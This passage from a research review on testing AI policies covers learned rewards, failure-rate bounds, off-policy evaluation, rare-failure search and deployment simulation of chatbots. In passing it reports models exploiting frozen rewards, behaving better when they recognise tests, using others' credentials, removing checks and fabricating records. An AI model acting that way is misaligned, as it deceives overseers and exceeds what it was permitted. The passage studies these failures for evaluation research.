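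| Fine-tuning, then helpfulness and harmlessness scores alone | 73.8% | 75.9% |

Using the learned reward improved on imitation alone in both cases. For Gemma, however, maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores worked better than learning how to weigh them. All of these results depend on one judge, which may favour certain styles or lengths.

In the main runs, Wiliński and colleagues kept retraining the classifier on the policy's latest answers. When they froze it instead and used it to train the fine-tuned Qwen model, the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier gave length a large positive weight, so it eventually rated the policy's answers as more like demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. The frozen reward produced a win rate of only 58.1%.

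Retraining the classifier kept answers at about 648 tokens. Leaving length out of the features worked almost as well. Without it, the win rate was 83.7% with a frozen classifier and 84.6% with retraining. A developer who had read the weights beforehand could have removed the length feature and avoided most of the damage. But reading the weights only helps with features the developer chose to include. Two of the eight were scores from another language model, and the weights don't show that model's faults.

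### Keeping the reward apart from the policy

Malomgré and Simoens (2026) argue in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that developers should not learn a reward and a policy together, because the reward then depends on what that policy happened to explore, and their work on the reward is lost when they move to a new model. In McKinney and colleagues' experiments, rewards that had worked for the original policy often failed to train a new one, which lends this argument some support.

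Malomgré and Simoens propose learning the reward directly from examples of expert behaviour, without any policy. The reward scores situations by how closely they resemble the examples, and people can then inspect and edit it. They describe three ways to edit:

- Changing the function that converts the score into a reward, which adjusts the reward everywhere at once.
- Adding corrective examples, which changes the reward in one area.
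- Altering the weights of the network itself, which risks damaging what it has learned about other situations.

Simple methods that compare a situation with stored examples are easy to correct in one place, but they often fail on complex data. Deep networks generalise much better but are harder to correct safely.

Editing would follow a repeating cycle. Automated "red team" agents search for situations that the reward scores wrongly, while other agents direct them to areas the examples don't cover. A system groups the faults so that experts see the most informative ones first. Every correction must then withstand new attacks and pass a set of older test cases before an expert approves it.

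They call the result "verifiably safer", but passing such tests shows only that the search found no further faults. Their paper is a proposal illustrated with a toy world and doesn't measure whether the cycle works.

It also leaves open how a policy uses the edited reward. In one version, the score only guides learning. It enters the main reward through potential shaping, with a potential that changes over time, so the best policy stays the same even if the main reward favours something dangerous. For policies that are unsafe to begin with, Malomgré and Simoens would therefore use the score as a hard penalty. The policy then maximises a total that includes a learned reward, and can gain by finding situations where the penalty is wrongly low. Auditing may reduce the number of such situations, but a policy can still exploit a frozen reward in the way Wiliński and colleagues saw.

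### Inferring what a trained model was optimised for

Developers can also apply inverse reinforcement learning to a finished language model to find a reward that would explain its behaviour. According to Wiliński and colleagues, Joselowitz and colleagues tried this in 2024 on models trained with RLHF, using a maximum-margin method related to Ng and Russell's original one. Their reward model mapped the language model's internal activations to a single score. They then trained models on the recovered rewards to test how well those rewards worked.

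An audit of this kind searches for the reward that best fits the behaviour, and no policy has to act on that reward in the world. Over-optimisation becomes a danger only if someone trains a policy on the recovered reward, as Joselowitz and colleagues did in their evaluation.

A recovered reward is hard to interpret. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, so one that looks harmless may be one of several that fit. A successful training run shows that the reward is useful for producing similar behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model pursues that reward.

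Reward-seeking is an especially hard case. If a model is honest because it believes its grader rewards honesty, and the grader does, its ordinary behaviour fits a reward for honesty perfectly. Auditors who observe only this behaviour would conclude that the model values honesty. To detect the difference, they would have to test the model in situations where it believes the grader rewards something else, as Højmark and colleagues did.

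## How much testing does a policy need before it is trusted?

Skalse and colleagues told developers to validate a policy before deploying it, but did not say how much validation is enough. The simplest method is to run the policy many times and count the failures. If it never fails, the number of trials gives an upper limit on how often it could still fail in use.

### What a clean record rules out

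Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a policy completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At that confidence, 300 clean trials rule out failure rates above 1 in 100, and 300,000 rule out rates above 1 in 100,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

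To pass such a test reliably, a policy has to be much safer than the test can show. A policy that fails on average once in a million trials still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000. A single failure in those trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 63,000.

The more heavily a policy is used, the lower its failure rate must be. If a chatbot holds a million conversations a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means about ten failures a day. To support a claim that it averages less than one a day, testers need three million conversations without a failure, which is three days' worth of use. Clean trials alone can therefore never support a claim that a policy will average less than one failure over as many uses as there were trials.

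### Driving 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

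That is the easiest claim to support, and it assumes that no death occurs. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for other claims and for less serious events:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', given a clean record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
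| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The test in the last row has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles to detect the difference in the number of deaths.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But putting 100,000 cars on public roads is closer to releasing them than to testing them first.

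A reliability researcher argued in the same discussion that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to earlier evidence, since nobody would develop a car without precautions. Suppose design reviews and track tests justify a 90% chance that a car's fatality rate is half the human rate, and leave a 10% chance that it is twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance of the higher rate falls to about 2%. This approach needs far fewer miles, but the conclusion depends on the initial 90%, which the driving can't test.

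### When a clean record misleads

The 3/n bound requires independent trials. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 prompts 100 times each, and the model always does the same thing when given the same prompt. The 300,000 trials then contain no more information than 3,000 would, and the bound is 1 in 1,000.

The trials must also match the conditions in which the policy will be used. A sweeping robot's lack of failures on ordinary floors is no evidence about how it will behave on floors with permanent stains. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence about drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If only 3,000 of 300,000 test conversations are in Welsh and none of them fails, the failure rate for Welsh speakers could still be 1 in 1,000. Strictly, the developer must also restart the count of trials after any change to the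 policy. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, its test results don't show how it will behave in use either.

Finally, someone has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who see "zero events" reported to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a checker notices only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it misses one kind completely, as the people judging the robotic hand did, more trials will not reveal that kind. Using the learned reward as the checker is especially risky, because training pushes the policy towards failures that the reward scores highly.

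The mailing-list researcher considered the arithmetic useful even though real tests never meet its assumptions. If the evidence can't support a safety claim even under ideal assumptions, the claim is clearly too optimistic.

### Using logged data instead of new trials

Trials cost money, and a bad policy can do harm during them. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records of what an older policy did to estimate the return of a new one without running it. The basic method, importance sampling, gives each recorded run a weight:

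estimate = (1/n) × sum over runs i of wᵢ × Gᵢ

wᵢ = product over steps t of π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ)

Here Gᵢ is the discounted total reward in run i, and π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that a policy takes the recorded action in the recorded state. A run that the new policy would produce three times as often as the old one counts three times. The formula needs no model of the environment, because the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy took it. The estimate is correct on average if the old policy has some chance of taking each action that the new one might take.

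Suppose the old policy chooses action A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9, and the new policy reverses these probabilities. A earns 1 point and B earns nothing, so the new policy's expected return is 0.9. A log of 1,000 choices by the old policy contains about 100 As. Each has a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the estimate is about 900/1,000 = 0.9.

The weights multiply over a sequence of steps. If the old policy chooses A ten times in a row, the weight is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. Suppose only such a run earns the point. The new policy earns it 35% of the time, and the old policy once in 10 billion runs. A log of a million runs almost certainly contains no such run, so the estimate is 0. If the log does contain one, the estimate is about 3,500, although the true return can't exceed 1. The average over many logs is correct only because very rare, enormous overestimates balance the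 usual underestimate.

The method works much better when the two policies are similar. If, at each of ten steps, the new policy takes the logged action with probability 0.55 and the old one took it with probability 0.5, the final weight is only 2.6. A quantilizer never gives an answer more than 1/q times as often as its reference policy, so no weight exceeds 1/q. Limiting how far training can move a policy therefore makes the policy easier to evaluate from the reference policy's logs. The logs are least useful for evaluating policies that have learned to do something new, including those that have found a way to exploit the reward.

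Another approach is to fit a model that predicts the new policy's return, but the estimate then includes the model's errors. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the *doubly robust* estimator, which combines the two approaches by using importance weights to correct the model's prediction. If the prediction is good, the large weights multiply only small errors.

### A lower bound, or no solution

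An estimate alone doesn't show whether a policy is good enough. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh therefore calculated a lower bound on the new policy's return that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the bound

average weighted return − b × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

where b is the largest possible weighted return and δ is the accepted chance of error. In the ten-step example, with a million logged runs and δ = 0.05, this subtracts about 4.3 million from a quantity that should lie between 0 and 1.

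Thomas and colleagues solved this by capping the weighted returns. If returns are never negative, a cap can only lower their average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true return. A lower cap makes the result more stable but discards more of the return, so they chose the cap using a separate part of the data. Even with a cap, if a log contains none of the successful ten-step runs, the bound is no higher than zero and the developer can't approve the policy, even if it is good.

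In *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues built a test of this kind into the learning algorithm. They called such algorithms *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a solution behaves unacceptably, and a tolerated probability of error δ. The algorithm must satisfy

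P(g(returned solution) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

1. Divide the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's g that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or below. Otherwise, return "no solution found", which counts as acceptable.

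In one application, the algorithm adjusted a simulated insulin controller, and the unacceptable behaviour was making dangerously low blood sugar more common.

The second part of the data has to stay out of the search because a search that tests many policies on it can find one that passes by luck. If 100 unacceptable policies each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will pass. The same problem arises if a developer gets "no solution found", adjusts the training and tries again on the same held-back data. After ten independent attempts with unacceptable candidates, the chance of a wrong approval could be 40%.

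This design is a precise version of what Skalse and colleagues recommended. A developer can use a flawed learned reward to find the candidate, because the guarantee depends only on the safety test. But the test needs a trustworthy measure of g. If that measure also comes from the learned reward, the guarantee covers only what the learned reward measures. The guarantee also doesn't cover harms that the user never specified, and it doesn't reduce the data needed to rule out rare harms. Nor does it ensure that the algorithm returns a policy, since an algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would satisfy it.

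### A short exam for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) proposed a test in which a person asks a robot a few questions, and the answers show whether its policy is optimal under the person's reward. This is easier than estimating the policy's return, which they note often takes a lot of data when done from logs.

If a robot always takes the best action under its own reward, and both its reward and the person's are weighted sums of the same features, a test can check the robot's weights. These can differ from the person's as long as they lead to the right actions. Whenever one action is better than another under the person's reward, it must also be better under the robot's, which gives an inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy. Many of these inequalities follow from the others, so a short test can leave them out.

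Suppose the sweeping robot values each step on a clean floor at c and each sweep at −b. The owner's values are c = 2 and b = 1. With a discount factor of ½, cleaning the floor and then waiting is worth c − b, and leaving the floor dirty is worth 0. The robot will clean a dirty floor if c > b, and leave a clean one alone if b > 0. Two questions are therefore enough:

- Would the robot rather clean a dirty floor once or leave it dirty?
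- Would it rather wait on a clean floor or sweep it again?

A robot with c = 10 and b = 1 also passes, as it should, because it behaves exactly as the owner wants.

Brown and colleagues gave a similar example, in which a robot must cross an island to a goal while avoiding water. The test for it also takes two questions. In a driving simulator, they generated tests from a simulated person's comparisons, and one six-question test correctly separated the aligned rewards from the misaligned ones in their evaluation. In a pilot study, a test generated from real people's comparisons was 72% accurate.

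The tester has to know the person's reward, or be able to infer it, because it determines both the questions and the right answers. If a developer uses a learned reward instead, a policy that shares the learned reward's errors will pass. The robot's reward must also use the same features as the person's. For example, a robot rewarded for the act of cleaning, instead of for a clean floor, would answer both questions above correctly but would scrub forever at a permanent stain.

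The kind of question a tester asks also matters. Brown and colleagues show that a tester who can only observe a robot's actions can't certify exact alignment, because a policy that chooses randomly might act differently next time. Asking the robot about its preferences avoids this problem, but only if it answers according to the reward it acts on, which a policy that has learned to please its grader might not do.

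Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) object in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* that this kind of test can't repair a wrong reward or verify how a robot will perform in new situations. Brown and colleagues proved that two questions can cover infinitely many environments, to within a chosen error, but their proof requires a tester who can construct any test environment and read the robot's whole policy in it.

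Mahmud and colleagues have the robot explain its learned reward by showing how much each feature contributes. In their example, a self-driving car learns from drivers who stop for people walking dogs, and the data contain no dogs on their own. If the explanation shows that dogs have hardly any weight, the tester can correct the reward before the car meets a dog without its owner. This method needs no examples of the new situation, but the tester has to recognise from the explanation that the reward is wrong.

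### Many simulated trials and a few real ones

Robots that handle objects need physical trials, and somebody has to reset the scene after each one. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, describes a team at the Toyota Research Institute that ran 50 real trials for each task, policy and condition. Even if all 50 trials succeeded, the true failure rate could still be 6%. Estimating a success rate to within ten percentage points can take about 100 trials.

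Simulated trials are cheap but may be wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, ran some trials both in reality and in simulation and used these pairs to correct a much larger set of simulations:

estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of all simulated trials. In the paired trials, it succeeds 78% of the time in simulation and 70% in reality. The correction is −8 points, so the estimated real success rate is 72%. As in the doubly robust estimator, trustworthy data correct a prediction that is easier to obtain. The estimate is right on average however inaccurate the simulator is, but it is precise only if the gap between real and simulated scores varies little from trial to trial.

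Badithela and colleagues first took a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and tested it with other objects. They tried 60 objects in both real and simulated trials, and up to 700 more in simulation alone. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Adding simulation narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale where complete success scores 1. This saved over 25% of the real trials needed to reach the same precision without simulation. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was just over 20%. When they used only the easier starting positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation brought no benefit.

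Luo and colleagues use a related method that multiplies the simulated scores by a factor chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate. With n paired trials and k additional simulations, the variance is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × variance of the real scores

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. Even unlimited simulation can only reduce the variance to 1 − ρ² of its original value. That is about half for a correlation of 0.72 and a fifth for 0.9. Badithela and colleagues report smaller savings, but their confidence intervals hold for any number of trials. They warn that the intervals from Luo and colleagues' method don't have this guarantee, and in a test with two simulators those intervals became less reliable as they added simulations.

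*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compared estimates of this kind with a larger set of real trials. The researchers had two robot policies grasp a specially shaped object. For each policy, they made three estimates from 20 real trials apiece, with and without 1,000 simulations, and ran 300 further real trials as a reference:

| Policy | 20 real trials only | With simulations | 300 real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
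| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

Simulation made the estimates much more consistent and brought each one closer to the reference. But averaging the three estimates for each policy gave a result no closer to the reference than the real trials alone did. The experiment can't show whether some error remains, because it has only three estimates per policy on one task and the reference is uncertain by about five points.

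Choosing between policies is often easier than measuring how well one performs, but the best of several policies may still be unsafe. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a network that predicts what a robot's cameras would see after each action. It ranked eight policies in nearly the same order as real trials did, using 100 hours of graphics processor time. *RACE* (2026) ranks saved versions of a policy by their predictions on recorded successful runs, without new trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that scoring a robot's progress, instead of only success or failure, can reduce the real trials needed for a comparison by about 45%.

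With all of these methods, the zero-failure bound still applies to failures that the simulator can't reproduce. If simulation and reality agree in all 60 paired trials, they could still disagree in up to 5% of cases, and more simulations alone wouldn't lower that figure. Luo and colleagues describe their method as only one part of validation, and say that developers must also measure rare extremes and test for known kinds of failure.

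## How can rare failures be found before release?

Nearly all trials in a random test use conditions that the policy handles well, so the test can miss rare failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained five simulated humanoid agents to stand, and the median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 50,000 random episodes on that agent would have had a 63% chance of seeing no falls. Even with 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's whole training, the chance would have been 7%.

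A tester can find rare failures more efficiently by concentrating on conditions where failure is likely. These conditions are hard to identify, because a policy that almost never fails provides almost no examples of failure to learn from.

### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues got their examples from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell much more often. They used the training records to train a network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. To find a failure, the tester draws many starting conditions at random, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance, and repeats. This saves time because making a prediction is much faster than running an episode.

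The predictor doesn't have to get the overall failure rate right. If it overestimates every condition's chance of failure by a factor of 1,000, it still ranks the conditions in the same order, so the tester picks the same ones.

The tester has deliberately chosen hard conditions, so the estimate of the failure rate has to correct for that choice. Importance weights can be used for this, as they were for logged data. Each failure counts p(x)/q(x) times, where p(x) is how often starting condition x comes up in use and q(x) is how often the tester chooses it.

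Suppose 1% of starting positions are awkward, and the humanoid falls from 1 in 1,000 of those and from no others. Its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A tester who chooses awkward positions half the time gives each awkward trial a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. In 10,000 trials, the tester will see about five falls, so the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.02/10,000, or 1 in 100,000.

The estimate is most precise when q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x), where f(x) is the true chance of failure in condition x. If two conditions come up equally often but one is 100 times as likely to lead to failure, that one should get 10 times as many trials.

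Uesato and colleagues also tested a simulated car on randomly generated tracks, where hitting a wall counted as failure. The table gives the median number of trials needed to find one failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time:

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
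| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Driving: estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid: estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The predictor reduces the testing needed by much less when the goal is to estimate the failure rate, because the tester has to sample every kind of failure rather than find one bad starting position. Better estimates still help developers choose between policies. Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 saved versions of the humanoid, so it could not distinguish between them. The version chosen using the predictor-guided estimates was over three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

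### When the final policy fails differently

The method assumes that the weaker versions' failures are related to the final one's. Suppose the final humanoid also falls from 1 in 50,000 ordinary positions, which the predictor rates as safe. The true failure rate is then about 1 in 34,000. The tester's 10,000 trials include 5,000 ordinary ones, and there is a 90% chance that none of these ends in a fall. If none does, the estimate stays near 1 in 100,000, about a third of the true rate. If one does, its weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about seven times the true rate. As with logged data, the estimate is right on average but usually too low.

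Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the directed ones and using the estimate from the random tests if they find several failures. This takes at most twice as much testing as random tests alone. For the humanoid, they also designed the predictor to assign a higher chance of failure to conditions unlike any in its training data. Neither measure helps much with a new kind of failure that is too rare for random tests to find and occurs in familiar-looking conditions.

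Policies trained on learned rewards may be especially prone to new kinds of failure. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with rubrics, answers made up largely of headings and placeholder lists appeared late in training. A predictor trained only on earlier versions of the policy might have had no examples of that fault.

### Searching for the likeliest path to failure

Some failures depend on a sequence of events more than on a starting condition. *Adaptive stress testing* treats the search for such a sequence as a reinforcement learning problem. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They trained an agent to cause near collisions by controlling how simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. Its reward had three parts:

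- At every step, the agent received the logarithm of the probability density of the manoeuvre it chose, according to a model based on radar records of real flights.
- If the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, the agent received a bonus.
- If they never came that close, it lost points in proportion to the closest distance between them.

The log-likelihoods of the steps add up to the log-likelihood of the whole path. With a large enough bonus, the agent therefore looks first for any near collision and then for the most likely one. Among failed attempts, the distance penalty is smallest for those that came closest. The method needs no access to the inner workings of ACAS X, because the agent can steer the simulator just by choosing its random seeds.

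In 100 encounters between two aircraft, the search found a near collision in 18. Random simulation found none in the same computing time. In one case, the aircraft swapped altitudes during the five seconds it took a pilot to respond, so the instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the other. In some encounters between three aircraft, the system instructed all three to follow the same climb rate, because it coordinated aircraft only in pairs. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

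The search uses the simulator's probabilities to find the most likely path to a failure, and these may not match reality. Some of the near collisions required sudden, aggressive manoeuvres, which Lee and colleagues think are even rarer than their model implies, because real pilots receive earlier warnings that the simulator left out. The search may also miss more likely paths. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars and found more likely failures with deep reinforcement learning than with tree search, the technique used for ACAS X.

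### Finding a failure and measuring a rate

The search was designed to cause near collisions, so the 18 it found don't mean that ACAS X fails in 18% of encounters. In about six million encounters simulated without such a search, a later prototype had about one near collision per 5,700 encounters.

Testers also can't infer the total failure rate from the most likely failure. Suppose the most likely path to failure has a probability of one in a million, and 1,000 other paths each have a probability of one in ten million. The total is about 1 in 10,000, and fixing the most likely path would lower it by only 1%.

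Finding one failure gives developers something to fix, and finding the most likely one helps them decide what to fix first. But whether the policy is safe enough to release depends on the probability of failure. Estimating that requires either random trials or trials directed towards failures, with the results weighted to correct for how the trials were chosen.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

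A language model may answer the same query safely 9,999 times and dangerously once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. They measured this for a small sample of queries and used the highest values to forecast what would happen with many more queries.

They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples, suggests that for high enough scores

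ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that about one query in n will exceed:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

(Jones and colleagues print this with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the previous line.) Each time n grows tenfold, ln p shrinks by the same factor. Suppose 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the top query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the top query in 100,000. A developer who has never seen a harmful answer could therefore predict that some query will elicit one 10% of the time.

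Jones and colleagues tested requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method also had a larger average error.

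To save computing time, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test that sampled full answers, the forecasts were right three-quarters of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 14 on questions where no system prompt in the sample had raised the probability above 50%.

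The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, while a popular chatbot may receive billions of queries a day. The method also assumes that the sample and the later queries come from the same source, which is not true when attackers adapt to the model. Each forecast depends on ten queries, so a different sample can change it considerably.

### Measuring smaller probabilities

Jones and colleagues suggested that importance sampling could reduce the number of samples needed to measure elicitation probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled from an altered copy of the model that refuses less often, then corrected the estimate with importance weights. Their results matched those of ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

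They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could greatly raise the risk. For one model, a paraphrase raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Testing only one wording of each question is therefore a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

Angell and colleagues then repeated the forecasting exercise with 25 paraphrases each of 309 questions. Estimates from 30% of these queries predicted the worst risk in the other 70% well. This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues' because the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and because the random split put paraphrases of the same question in both groups.

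An altered copy of the model produces the failures its designers had in mind. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original model. The model writes many answers in parallel, and the method pauses at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to turn harmful. It copies the likelier ones and drops some of the others, while keeping each group's total weight the same. Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished answers seem likely to turn harmful. The method might continue 50 copies of those two, each with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of the copies turn harmful and nothing else does, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. The estimate is right on average however the method groups the answers, though bad grouping makes it less precise.

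In one test, Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small model wrote very toxic stories, then widened the definition of toxic and reused the same samples to estimate the new rate. Two methods that aim at a chosen failure, including Angell and colleagues', underestimated the new rate by about 60%. Three of the four versions of Liu and colleagues' method were within about 2% of it.

### What an empty search shows

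A directed search can find nothing because the failure doesn't exist or because the search missed it. Lee and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation applied to the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which they found no near collision. Jones and colleagues note that an optimiser may search the wrong kind of input or get stuck before it reaches the worst input.

Even methods designed to measure small probabilities can wrongly return zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied outputs that small language models produce for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. For the rarest of these outputs, methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and estimated the probability as zero. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, a directed method returned zero for a kind of harmful answer that the model gave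 about 1 time in 400. With the same budget of 1,024 samples, ordinary sampling would have had a 92% chance of finding at least one such answer.

A search that finds no failures therefore bounds the failure rate only in the conditions it sampled, and the n in the 3/n bound can't be the total number of directed trials. Suppose the humanoid's tester again splits 10,000 trials equally between awkward and ordinary positions, and sees no falls. The 5,000 awkward trials provide strong evidence about only 1% of use. The other 99% was tested with just 5,000 trials, so the overall failure rate could still be as high as 6 in 10,000. If all 10,000 trials had been random, the bound would have been 3 in 10,000.

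## Do tests of language models predict how they behave after release?

Tests before release can bound a chatbot's failure rate only if they resemble the conversations people will have with it. Most tests of language models use prompts that someone wrote or chose to make the model fail, rather than to resemble those conversations.

### The usual evidence

Developers write scenarios meant to make a model misbehave, such as a coding task that it can't complete without cheating. They also collect prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, such as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which come from real conversations.

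In an automated audit, another AI system tests the model by setting up situations and looking for bad behaviour. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 ran 2,300 sessions on about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, part of an outside summary of the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model). OpenAI gives its auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for faults. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these agents caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that were in the way, and making up records without telling the user.

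Tests like these reveal faults, and fixing them can help in real use. OpenAI reports that when it improved a long-running agent's results on tests built from real incidents, the agent also behaved more safely after deployment. But such tests are poor at predicting behaviour after release, for three reasons given in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). First, they cover only the misbehaviour that somebody thought to test for. Second, their prompts are far from typical. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the Challenging Prompts about harassment, but only about 0.06% of its replies to real users contained harassment. Third, models often recognise that they are being tested.

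An unrepresentative test can still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one, but it sometimes gets this wrong. GPT-5.1 produced disallowed sexual content on 6.6% of the relevant Challenging Prompts and GPT-5.2 on only 3.9%, but in real use the rate rose from 53 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1 to 89 with GPT-5.2.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tested an alternative called *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

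1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off just after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit on these replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, and use it to count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecasts for the new model.
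5. After release, apply the same procedure to the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

If 20 of 100,000 simulated replies contain hate speech, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. The developer doesn't have to guess which prompts might cause hate speech, because the sample contains such prompts about as often as users send them. The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't show how users would respond to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

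The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The results describe only part of the models' use, because all the conversations were with the versions that reason before answering and came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study also left out business customers, programmers using the models through OpenAI's API, and any conversation with an attached file.

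The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some were disallowed content, such as hate speech, and others were misaligned actions, such as lying about what a tool had returned. GPT-5 did the grading both before and after release. If it always missed a particular fault, that fault would be missing from both the forecast and the measured outcome, and the forecast would look accurate.

### How good were the forecasts?

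The simplest question is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Nine kinds also had Challenging Prompts, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. This is how often each method got the direction right:

| Change in the real rate | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

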